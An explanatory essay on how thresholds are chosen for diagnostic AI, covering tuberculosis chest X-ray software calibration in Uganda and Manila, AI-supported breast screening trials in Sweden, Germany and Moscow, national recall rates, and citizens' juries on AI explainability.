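London's politicians want more than a veto. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly's Transport Committee recommends that the government give TfL the power to license the services itself, and objects that the cars now on trial are not wheelchair accessible. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, wants to cap the number of robotaxis, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*.

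TfL may be able to get some of this under the existing law. It has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide on consent, and could say there that it will refuse any application for more than a certain number of cars, or any without wheelchair access. Companies would then have a reason to meet those conditions before applying. TfL would have much less influence once a service was running, because the national agency monitors the permits and decides whether to change, suspend or withdraw them.

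## Chest X-ray software: who sets the alarm level

A health service that buys software to look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays has more control over it than an English city has over robotaxis, because the user sets the threshold for raising an alarm.

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than ten million people develop it each year and that health authorities never learn of over three million of them. Screening teams look for these people with mobile X-ray machines, often in places with few radiologists. Software gives each X-ray a score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product. If the score is above the threshold, the person provides a sputum sample, which a laboratory checks for the bacterium, usually with a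 molecular test called Xpert. These tests cost money, and a laboratory can run only a limited number each day.

Sung and colleagues screened 52,835 people in Uganda, and only 23 of the 919 with scores between 0.4 and 0.59 (2.5%) tested positive, so the score is not a probability. Products also use their scales differently. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on these programs, cites a South African comparison of 12 products. At a threshold of 0.5, one found 89.1% of the cases and another found fewer than half.

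As with biopsies, the right threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. But a false alarm here leads to a sputum test, which is much less likely to injure the patient than a biopsy. Most of the harm falls on the health service, which pays for the test, and on other patients, who may have to wait for theirs.

### What WHO recommends

The World Health Organization (WHO) first endorsed the software in 2021, when it recommended that programs may replace human readers in screening people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis (WHO, 2021). The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes three independent evaluations of three products. The evaluators set each product to find 90% of cases and compared its specificity with that of human readers. The results overlapped so much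 that WHO's experts saw little difference between the software and the readers.

In June 2025 WHO approved six products after a new round of independent testing, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO has not set a universal threshold. It says that calibrating the threshold for each product, setting and population is essential, because the same product at the same threshold had performed very differently from place to place.

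WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a toolkit from April 2021, explains how a national tuberculosis programme can do this:

1. **Decide whom to screen and where.** A city hospital and a village screening campaign may need separate studies.
2. **Choose a study design.** The programme can test everyone who comes, or combine known patients with people known to be free of the disease. The second design is cheaper, but its participants may not resemble the people the programme will screen.
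3. **Work out how many people to include.** Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes 138 people with tuberculosis. If 2% of the population has the disease, the team has to screen 6,900 people to find them, and if 0.5% has it, 27,600.
4. **X-ray everyone and test everyone's sputum,** whatever the score.
5. **Upload the results to an online tool.** For each possible threshold, it calculates the sensitivity, the specificity, the number of missed cases and the cost of testing.
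6. **Choose a threshold** that fits the programme's goals and the costs it will accept.

The value judgement comes in the last step, and WHO leaves it to the programme.

Testing people with low scores is expensive, but without it nobody knows how many cases the software misses. The Ugandan team did not test people who scored below 0.1. It assumed that 0.1% of them would have tested positive, which gave a sensitivity of 79.1% at a threshold of 0.5. If 0.3% would have, the sensitivity was only 65.6%. Teams that don't test people with low scores see their false alarms every day, as negative test results, but not their missed cases, so they are likely to worry too much about wasted tests.

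Many programmes can't afford the full study. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, lists three simpler strategies: recalibrating the threshold in repeated rounds, adjusting it when problems arise, or setting it once and leaving it ("set and forget").

### One threshold, different results

Chen and colleagues also review a comparison of five products in seven countries, which covered 3,927 adults who had been coughing for at least two weeks. The researchers found the score at which one product, CAD4TB, caught 90% of cases across the seven countries combined. At that score, it caught 80% of cases in Tanzania and 95.5% in the country where it did best. Each country had few patients, so some of this spread may be due to chance. But three-quarters of the Tanzanian patients had low levels of bacteria in their sputum, and such cases are harder to see on an X-ray.

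Lowering the threshold until the software caught 90% of the Tanzanian cases would have cut its specificity there to 47.6%. More than half of the people without tuberculosis would then have needed a laboratory test. Finding each extra case takes more tests in Tanzania than in South Africa, so Tanzania could choose to miss more cases even if Tanzanians minded missed cases just as much.

For some groups, no threshold gives good results. In a Zambian study, the software had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 72% among people without HIV, but 82% and 65% among people with HIV, whose weakened immune systems can make tuberculosis look less typical. Moving the threshold can improve one of these lower figures only by worsening the other. Instead of leaving the decision to the software, WHO recommends that people with HIV who have symptoms of tuberculosis, or who are seriously ill, get laboratory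 tests straight away.

People who have had tuberculosis have the opposite problem, because old scars look like active disease. In the South African comparison, one product's specificity at a threshold of 0.5 was 87.3% among people who had never had the disease and 37.3% among people who had. A higher threshold for former patients would reduce testing but could miss people whose disease has come back. Chen and colleagues would rather have someone compare the new X-ray with earlier ones.

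Sung and colleagues calculated, by sex and age, the score at which 2% of people would test positive in the laboratory, or one case per 50 tests. It was about 0.5 for men of all ages and for women under 40, but 0.89 for women of 40 and over. Using a separate threshold for each of the four sex and age groups raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% without lowering specificity.

With these thresholds, a 50-year-old woman with a score of 0.7 would go home without a test, while a man of the same age with the same score would get one. In several studies, the software already misses tuberculosis more often in women than in men. In one, it found 98% of the men with the disease and 88% of the women. Better data would not settle where to set the threshold for older women, because that depends on the health service's goal. A service that wants to find as many cases as possible with a limited number of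 tests should raise the threshold, while one that wants women with tuberculosis to have the same chance of being found as men should lower it.

### Ten thousand people, two disease rates

The Ugandan figures show how the disease rate, the budget and values each affect the choice of threshold. Sung and colleagues estimate that the software has a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8% at the maker's recommended threshold of 0.5, and 89.9% and 83.6% at a threshold of 0.1. Suppose that two teams each screen 10,000 people with this software, one in a place where 1% of people have tuberculosis, slightly more than the Ugandan team found, and the other where 4% do. The example assumes that the software is equally accurate in both places and that everyone it flags can provide sputum.

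| Disease rate | Threshold | Cases missed | Laboratory tests used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 21 | 594 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 | 1,714 |
| 4% | 0.5 | 84 | 816 |
| 4% | 0.1 | 40 | 1,934 |

Lowering the threshold leads to about 1,120 extra tests in either place. Those tests find 11 more cases where 1% of people have the disease, or about one per 100 tests, and 44 more where 4% have it, or about one per 25.

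If both teams are willing to run up to 50 tests to find one more case, the first should choose a threshold of 0.5 and the second 0.1, so their thresholds differ greatly even though their values are the same.

A limited budget can also hide a team's values. If each laboratory can run only 1,000 tests, both teams have to use the higher threshold, and the second team misses 84 cases instead of 40. An outsider might think that team cares less about missed cases than it does. Cheaper tests would change its decision without changing its values. HealthDay's *New WHO Guidance Aims To Speed Tuberculosis Testing* (2026) reports that newer tests cost less than half as much as many current ones. If money were the only limit, each team could afford 2,000 of the newer tests, enough for the lower threshold in either place.

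Two people who face the same disease rate and the same budget can still choose different alarm thresholds because their values differ. Where 4% of people have tuberculosis and there are enough tests, someone willing to run 50 tests to find one more case would set the threshold at 0.1, while someone willing to run only 20 would set it at 0.5.

### How a team in Manila chose

Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describe one such decision. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran a screening project with a truck-mounted X-ray machine in Tondo, a very poor and crowded district of Manila. From late 2022 the project used CAD4TB, which scores X-rays from 0 to 100.

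Before the software, radiologists at the site had sent 35% of people for a laboratory test. The team wanted to keep that share about the same, so that staff would accept the software and the work could go on as before. A threshold of 27 would have matched the radiologists' rate, but the team started at 25 to miss fewer cases.

The laboratory could accept 30 samples a day from people selected by the software's scores, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most 35% of them for testing. In the first two weeks it referred 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. The team also bought another testing machine and hired a technician, which shows that laboratory capacity is partly a choice too.

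Eight months later the team raised the threshold again, to 32, after finding that only 1.5% of people with scores from 28 to 31 tested positive. The laboratory did not force the decision this time, because the software was sending 32.6% of people for testing, which was under the limit. The team estimated that the change saved 402 tests and missed seven cases, or one case for every 57 tests saved.

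The maker recommended a threshold of 60. This would have saved 1,579 tests compared with a threshold of 28, but missed 88 of 340 cases, or one case for every 18 tests saved. The team called that unacceptable. Its decisions suggest that it thought finding one more case was worth 18 tests but not 57.

That range is only a rough guide to the team's values. The laboratory served many other health centres, so a saved test could go to another patient. The 340 cases include only people who scored at least 28, and some of the 88 would have had a test anyway because they had symptoms. Still, the range is more informative than the threshold itself, since only people who know the product can interpret a score of 32.

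In Uganda, Sung and colleagues instead lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.1 within five months, partly because they had spare testing capacity they wanted to use for research.

### Britain and the normal X-ray

Britain has a different shortage, with 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether software could report normal chest X-rays with no human involved, leaving radiologists to read the rest.

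In the cited studies, developers or researchers set the threshold very low so that the software could clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. It flagged more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, but its specificity was only 28% to 67%. Out of 1,000 normal X-rays, it would clear 280 to 670 and send the rest to a radiologist.

This sensitivity is much higher than the 90% that WHO's evaluators used for tuberculosis, but that does not mean the British care more about missed disease, because a false alarm does less harm in Britain. In Manila it uses up a scarce test, while in Britain it sends an X-ray to a radiologist who would have read it anyway under the present system. The software then saves less time than it might have, and Nash and colleagues warn that the flag could bias the radiologist and lead to unnecessary investigations, but the service is otherwise little worse off.

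The alternative to the software also differs. Many of the people who walk up to a screening truck would not otherwise have had an X-ray, so a program that finds 90% of the cases among them is a big improvement. In Britain, a radiologist would otherwise have read the X-ray, so a patient whom the software wrongly clears loses that opinion. WHO likewise notes that missing disease has different ethical consequences for people who sought care and people who didn't.

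A hospital could also clear more X-rays without changing the threshold, by widening the definition of "normal". Hospitals might differ on whether an old rib fracture counts as abnormal, for example. Nash and colleagues found no agreed definition and want the profession or regulators to set one. Setting it would also involve a value judgement, because someone has to decide which findings are too minor to need a radiologist's review.

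For now the question is theoretical in Britain, where radiation rules require a human to sign off every report. The European Union has already certified an Oxipit product to report normal X-rays without human review. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed letting it work autonomously. Those who opposed autonomous use were objecting to the absence of a human, and no choice of threshold would resolve that objection.

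### Who picks the number

If a health service doesn't choose a threshold, the software uses the maker's default. In Uganda, the default would have missed about a fifth of cases. In Manila, it would have missed about a quarter of the cases that the team's lower threshold found. A default may suit the places where the company tested its product, but the company doesn't know how many tests a laboratory in Tondo can run.

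Makers can also change the effect of a threshold after a health service has chosen it. Chen and colleagues describe an update to a product made by Lunit that raised the typical score from 0.35 to 0.61. If a service had kept its old threshold, specificity would have fallen from 45.8% to 23.1%. The service would have sent many more healthy people for tests without anyone there deciding to be more cautious. Chen and colleagues advise health services to stay on one version until they have tested the next one alongside it.

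When anyone deliberately chooses the alarm level, it is usually the people running the project. In Uganda they were researchers, and in Manila they were MSF staff, who consulted the city's health department about laboratory capacity. WHO expects national programmes to choose the level using a toolkit that WHO staff and outside specialists wrote. The toolkit's list of contributors and reviewers includes no patient group.

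Patients had little say in Manila either. MSF worked with community organisations to set up the screening, but Carnimeo and colleagues interviewed only ten health workers and five people from MSF and the national tuberculosis programme about the software. One staff member described a "sweet spot" between missing cases and overloading the laboratory. Another was comfortable taking no action when a patient had a negative result and mild symptoms, because the symptoms would persist if the patient had tuberculosis. But a colleague pointed out that people in Tondo often move away, for example when their work at the port ends. Someone who leaves with undiagnosed tuberculosis may not return to the same clinic and can infect others. Residents might have judged that risk differently from the staff.

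Chen and colleagues think that affected communities should help to decide how many missed cases are acceptable. Asking patients one at a time would not be enough, because almost anyone would want a free test that other people pay for. The residents of a district are better placed to judge, since they both catch the disease from people the software misses and wait in the queue for tests. A health service could use Carnimeo and colleagues' figures to ask them, without mentioning scores, whether finding one more neighbour with tuberculosis is worth 57 tests.

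## Breast screening: how many false alarms a country accepts

Breast screening programmes X-ray healthy women's breasts to find cancers before they cause symptoms. If the X-ray (a mammogram) looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more images, an ultrasound scan or sometimes a biopsy. The recall rate is the share of screened women whom the programme recalls. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. These false alarms, or false positives, cause anxiety, cost money and may put some women off coming again.

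Recalling fewer women means missing more cancers. Some of these become interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow quickly after the screening and others don't show up on a mammogram, so recalling more women would not have caught all of them.

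Screening can also harm women through overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have troubled them. These women may then have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Doctors can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed, so these cases appear as successes in screening statistics.

### Recall rates and the reasons for them

American programmes recall 10–12% of women in each round, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Breast Cancer*, a 2026 review, gives 2–5% for most European countries. Nearly half of American women have at least one false alarm in ten years of screening. In Europe, about 20% of women who attend every two years between the ages of 50 and 69 have at least one, according to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*.

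The table compares five countries. The Dutch figures come from van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, and the Australian ones from Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. The German and Swedish figures are for women whose mammograms radiologists read without AI in two studies described below. The American cancer figure is based on *Can mechanical imaging increase the specificity of mammography screening?*

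| Country | Recalled per 1,000 women | Cancers found per 1,000 | False alarms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100–120 | about 5 | 19–23 |
| Australia | 50 | 6 | 7 |
| Germany | 38 | 5.7 | 6 |
| Netherlands | 23 | 6.4 | 3 |
| Sweden | 19 | 5.0 | 3 |

One common explanation is the number of readers. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States, while the European standard is two, with a third to settle disagreements. In English data from *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, the first reader wanted to recall 9.57% of women at their first screening and 3.90% at later ones. After the second reader and any arbitration, the rates were 7.52% and 3.01%, just over a fifth lower. The same reduction would still leave the American rate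 at 8–9%.

Dutch radiologists also wanted to recall few women before anyone checked their work: 2.26%, almost the same as the final rate of 2.33%. They may be less inclined to recall a woman over a doubtful finding because a colleague will also look at it, but that is unlikely to account for a fivefold difference.

Lawsuits and payment may also raise American recall rates, though it is hard to know by how much. Radiologists risk being sued for missing a cancer, but rarely for recalling a healthy woman. Clinics that charge for each scan also have less reason to avoid recalls than programmes with fixed budgets.

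Many European programmes also have official targets for the share of women recalled. The Dutch target is under 2.5%, while the British targets are under 7% at first screenings and under 3% at later ones. A target can also raise the recall rate. Dutch radiologists used to recall only about 1% of women, but after a 2005 simulation suggested that a few more recalls would find many more cancers, they were advised to recall about 2%.

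Some of the gap could come from differences in how many women are being screened for the first time. First screenings lead to more recalls, partly because there are no earlier images for comparison. But many American women have a mammogram every year, while Dutch women have one every two years and British women every three. This should lead American radiologists to recall fewer women, because a missed cancer is less serious if the next mammogram is only a year away.

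### Weighing cancers against false alarms

Net benefit puts both kinds of mistake into one number. If a programme screens n people and raises TP true alarms and FP false ones,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt).

Here pt is the threshold probability of cancer, and pt/(1 − pt) is the weight given to each false alarm. As with biopsies, a threshold of 5% means that 19 false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer.

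Van der Waal and colleagues collected the data needed to use this formula. In 2019, 21 Dutch radiologists made 40,829 ratings of how suspicious a mammogram looked, on a scale from −100 to 100, during their normal work. The researchers then used the women's cancer diagnoses over the next two years to estimate the effect of a stricter or looser recall threshold. Each radiologist would find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 readings by recalling one more woman in every hundred, and 0.65 fewer by recalling one fewer.

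Suppose an American-style programme sets pt at 2%, so that finding one cancer is worth 49 false alarms, and a European-style programme sets it at 5%. These weights are invented, but the numbers of cancers and false alarms in the table follow from the Dutch results.

| Share recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Net benefit, American-style weight | Net benefit, European-style weight |
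|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.26% (current) | 5.80 | 16.8 | 5.46 | **4.92** |
| 3.26% | 6.09 | 26.5 | **5.55** | 4.70 |

The European-style programme should keep its current recall rate, but the American-style one should recall more women. That change would be as good as finding nine more cancers per 100,000 women with no extra false alarms.

The extra recalls cause about 33 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Recalling one fewer woman in every hundred would avoid only about 14 false alarms for each cancer missed. The current rate is therefore the best of the three for anyone who thinks finding a cancer is worth between 14 and 33 false alarms. Both figures are much higher than the Dutch average of three false alarms per cancer, because the last women a radiologist decides to recall have the least suspicious mammograms.

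Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the Dutch target needs no revision, since detection rises steeply up to a recall rate of about 2% and then levels off. The plateau shows where extra recalls start to find fewer cancers, but someone still has to judge whether those cancers are worth the false alarms. The researchers accept that this is ultimately a policy choice.

Net benefit also counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a true alarm. If overdiagnosis is common, each cancer found should get less weight, which raises pt and favours fewer recalls.

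### Thresholds for AI in Moscow

Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, used their own version of net benefit to set thresholds for three AI programs in Moscow. They tested it on mammograms from 663,606 women aged 40 or over. Compared with the popular method of maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity, it raised average sensitivity from 64% to 87% but lowered specificity from 80% to 49%. By their own figures, the share of healthy women whom the programs flagged rose from 20% to 51%, although they mistakenly write in their abstract that false positives fell threefold.

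Their method doesn't require anyone to decide how bad a false alarm is. They changed the formula to produce two curves, one based on correct results and one on errors, and put the threshold where the curves cross. At that threshold, all seven versions of the program were right about half the time and flagged about half of healthy women. It is hard to see why that should be the best balance for every program.

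Radiologists had marked 2.9% of the women as having suspicious findings. By the standard formula, the new thresholds would catch about 7 more of these cases per 1,000 women and cause about 300 more false alarms. They are therefore an improvement only for someone willing to accept about 45 more false alarms for each extra case caught.

Pamova and colleagues defend the choice by comparing costs. A false alarm costs at most 4,886 roubles (about $60), while treatment costs 305,131 roubles for a stage 1 cancer and 553,038 for stage 3. Treating a cancer at stage 1 instead of stage 3 saves enough to pay for about 51 false alarms. This would just about justify the new thresholds if every extra case were a cancer caught that much earlier. But the researchers checked the programs against radiologists' reports, not biopsies, so some of the extra cases were probably not cancers. They also want a radiologist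 to read every mammogram, though, so many false alarms would take a few minutes of reading time and not lead to a full set of tests.

### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women in southwest Sweden. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. For the other half, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but radiologists decided which women to recall.

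*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for cancers and recalls. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports those for interval cancers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
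| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

A better system can find more cancers with far fewer extra false alarms than a lower threshold would cause. The AI group had 76 more cancers found and only seven more false alarms. Finding 76 more cancers just by lowering the radiologists' threshold would have caused about 2,500 more false alarms, at the Dutch rate of 33 per cancer.

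It is less certain how much the extra detection helped the women. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Screening with AI also found more in situ cancers (68 against 45), which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. This could mean overdiagnosis, although the lowest-grade ones did not increase.

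The trial's design also involved value judgements. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they decided in advance to consider AI acceptable if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, given the work it would save. At the rate in the group without AI, a 20% increase would have been 35 more per 100,000 women.

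Local practice also influenced the thresholds. The maker had designed the scoring so that each score would apply to about a tenth of mammograms. The Swedish team used local women's scores to set a cut-off of 9.8, which would pick out the most suspicious 1%. The team told radiologists to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false. It also checked that the overall recall rate did not fall below 2.1%, the clinic's rate before the trial.

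Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists found six cancers in the 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. A country with too few radiologists might reasonably stop having them read these mammograms, while one with plenty might not.

### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a larger but non-randomised study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use a program called Vara, which tags some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist sees nothing suspicious in a mammogram that Vara rates as highly suspicious, the program displays an alert prompting the radiologist to look again.

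Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. These figures are statistically corrected because some radiologists used Vara mainly for mammograms it had already tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. Before the correction, recall was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4). Eisemann and colleagues checked the correction in several ways and got similar results, but MASAI avoided this problem by using random assignment.

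In situ cancers made up 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in Sweden. The team had not yet reported interval cancers.

The developers used earlier German mammograms to set two thresholds, one that would tag about 60% of mammograms as normal and one that would trigger alerts for 1.5%. These targets are shares of the workload and don't specify how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found. The alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two false alarms per cancer. Lowering the alert threshold would flag less suspicious mammograms, but there still seems to be room to do so.

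Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. If the software had cleared these women without a radiologist, it would have avoided 94 false alarms for each cancer missed. Both the American-style and the European-style programme in the example above would accept that trade, but someone willing to tolerate 100 false alarms to find one more cancer would not.

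Other studies also suggest that AI can find more cancers without more recalls. In one that Eisemann and colleagues cite, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection rose by 4% while recalls fell by 4%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, cites a non-randomised study with 17% higher detection and 32% fewer false positives. Results from programmes with two readers may not carry over to the United States, where only one radiologist reads each mammogram and AI therefore has no second reader to replace.

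### Taking the software abroad

In both MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists decided which women to recall. An American hospital that bought the same software could therefore keep recalling 11% of women. If the software instead recalled women automatically, using a threshold that produced the Dutch rate, American recalls might fall by about four-fifths, and doctors would find some cancers later. A Dutch screening programme that used a threshold producing the American rate would need follow-up appointments for four or five times as many women.

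Even when radiologists make the decisions, a threshold set elsewhere can change how much work they do. In Malmö, where radiologists read the MASAI mammograms, the AI gave a score of 10 to only 7% of the first 40,000 women in the AI group, instead of the intended 10%. Where more women scored 10, radiologists would have to do more second readings.

Updates cause problems for breast screening software, as they do for chest X-ray software. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%. Van der Waal and colleagues advise programmes to reassess the balance between recalls and cancers detected if they introduce AI.

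Local judgements can also enter through the test data. A program tuned to agree with Moscow's radiologists will tend to flag what they would find suspicious, wherever a hospital uses it.

### What women say they would accept

*Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* (Pillay, Guitard and colleagues, 2024) is a review of research on women's preferences, prepared for a Canadian task force that writes screening guidelines. In an American survey of 479 women in 2000, 80% said they would accept 100 false alarms for each life saved, 63% would accept 500 and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. Kerlikowske and Ernster (*Women should be fully informed of the potential benefits and harms*, 2000) objected that the survey had not described the physical and psychological effects a false alarm can have.

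These numbers are also per life saved. Screening finds several cancers for each death it prevents, so there are fewer false alarms per cancer found. If it found ten cancers for each death prevented (an invented figure), 500 false alarms per life saved would be 50 per cancer found.

In two older American studies, women who had come for a mammogram considered a smaller trade-off of 50 more false alarms per 1,000 women in return for finding two cancers earlier. In the first study, 86% of the 1,570 participants, who were mostly white, found this acceptable. The second had 911 participants, mostly from minorities, and 76% of white women found it acceptable, compared with 59% of Hispanic and 54% of Black women. Both studies probably overstate support because they left out women who avoid screening and because many participants greatly overestimated their chance of having a cancer detected.

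Researchers elsewhere have used choice experiments, in which people choose between imaginary screening programmes:

- Among 1,018 European women, over 60% would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, according to *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*. That is about seven false alarms per cancer.
- In France, 810 women would accept an average of 48 unnecessary biopsies per death prevented, though fewer than half would accept 30. A very tolerant minority raised the average.
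- In Singapore, cutting the false-positive rate from 30% to 5% made only 1.4% more of the 400 participants willing to attend.

Women can become less enthusiastic about screening when they learn that it would help few people. A New Zealand citizens' jury of 11 women considered public screening for women in their forties. After seeing evidence that suggested a small benefit and many false alarms, ten jurors changed from supporting it to opposing it.

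Overdiagnosis is harder to ask women about. Pillay and colleagues conclude that most women would probably accept up to six overdiagnosed cancers for each death prevented. But in one of the largest studies behind this conclusion, only 33% of participants could identify the correct definition of overdiagnosis. The evidence on false alarms is weaker still, and the studies did not establish the highest number women would accept.

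### Whether recall rates reflect national values

There is little evidence that the gap between 2% and 11% exists because Americans fear cancer more than Europeans do, or mind false alarms less. Most women in the European choice experiment would accept a false-positive rate several times higher than that of their own programmes.

Recall rates can also change faster than a country's values are likely to. The Dutch rate more than doubled after researchers published a simulation and radiologists received new advice. In Ireland, the rate at first screenings rose from about 5.5% to 10% between 2000 and 2019.

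Recall rates also differ widely within regions. European programmes recalled between 1.4% and 9.6% of women at later screenings in 2013–2017, and large differences remained after researchers allowed for age and screening intervals. American researchers have proposed best rates of 12–14%, 7–9% and, for one centre, 3–4%.

Pearce and colleagues surveyed 802 Australian women, and only 16% knew that their programme recalls about 500 women in every 10,000 and that about 60 of those recalled have cancer. The rest can hardly have endorsed this rate of false alarms, since they didn't know it.

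Institutions do reflect value judgements, but mostly those of the officials who set targets, the radiologists who follow them and the courts that decide what counts as negligence. Some of these people may share the public's views. Researchers could test whether Dutch and American women have different views by asking random samples of both the same question, such as whether they would accept 33 more false alarms to find one more cancer. If the answers were the same, women's values could not explain why one country recalls women nearly five times as often as the other.

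## Citizens' juries and patient surveys on diagnostic AI

Few of the Australian women Pearce and colleagues surveyed knew the basic facts about recalls from breast screening. A poll of people who lack such facts mostly collects uninformed opinions. A citizens' jury gives people the facts before asking for their views. Organisers pay jurors for several days' work, so the jurors have time to question experts and agree on recommendations.

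A poll measures what many people think now. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 people in the UK, 55% of whom said that technology improves the quality of care. Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, explain that a jury's recommendations are meant to be what the wider public would say if it could study and discuss the question. Nobody can check this directly, because the wider public never goes through that process.

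### Accuracy or an explanation

A program that finds complex patterns in medical data may be more accurate than a simple one, but people usually can't follow how it reaches its results. In February 2019, citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if this makes them less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

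The organisers advertised mainly on a job website and chose 36 of the 451 applicants, 18 for each jury. They tried to match England's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with automated decisions. Each juror received £500 for the five days. Three people with no stake in the result checked the materials for bias towards either answer.

The jurors discussed four uses of AI and, for each one, voted for one of three hypothetical systems. With the partial explanation, people would know which factors affect the program's output but not how they affect it.

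| Use | Less accurate than experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Judging whether offenders will reoffend | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors expected the most accurate program to save lives, waste fewer kidneys and free doctors for other work. They had also heard that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Someone in Coventry said of kidney matching, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". By contrast, a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors doubted that there was always one best candidate. They thought an explanation could help an offender change, and some considered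 the data on reoffending too subjective for accuracy to mean much.

Biased data can be a problem in medicine too. Jurors pointed out that only people who are well enough receive a donated kidney, so a program would have little information about sicker patients who might still benefit. An explanation might expose such a fault. Testing a program separately on different groups can also expose it. Such tests showed that tuberculosis software was less accurate in people with HIV.

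Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the witnesses differed between the medical and other cases. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two cases, jurors heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the system rather than be judged by it. A rejected applicant might have argued even harder for explanations, so it isn't clear that this imbalance exaggerated the difference.

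*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar result on accuracy from surveys. In one, people used a slider to trade accuracy against explainability. Doctors may see the matter differently, in part because they, unlike patients, often have to answer for the decision. In another survey, cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the researchers did not ask how much accuracy the physicians would give up for it.

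The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection in Britain, helped fund the juries and drew on them in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance tells organisations to consider the context when they explain AI decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues argue against a blanket legal right to an explanation, because it could leave patients with less accurate diagnoses.

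### The Australian national jury

In March and April 2023, Australia held the first national citizens' jury on AI in health care. Carter, Aquino and colleagues asked the jurors under what circumstances, if any, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease (*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, 2024).

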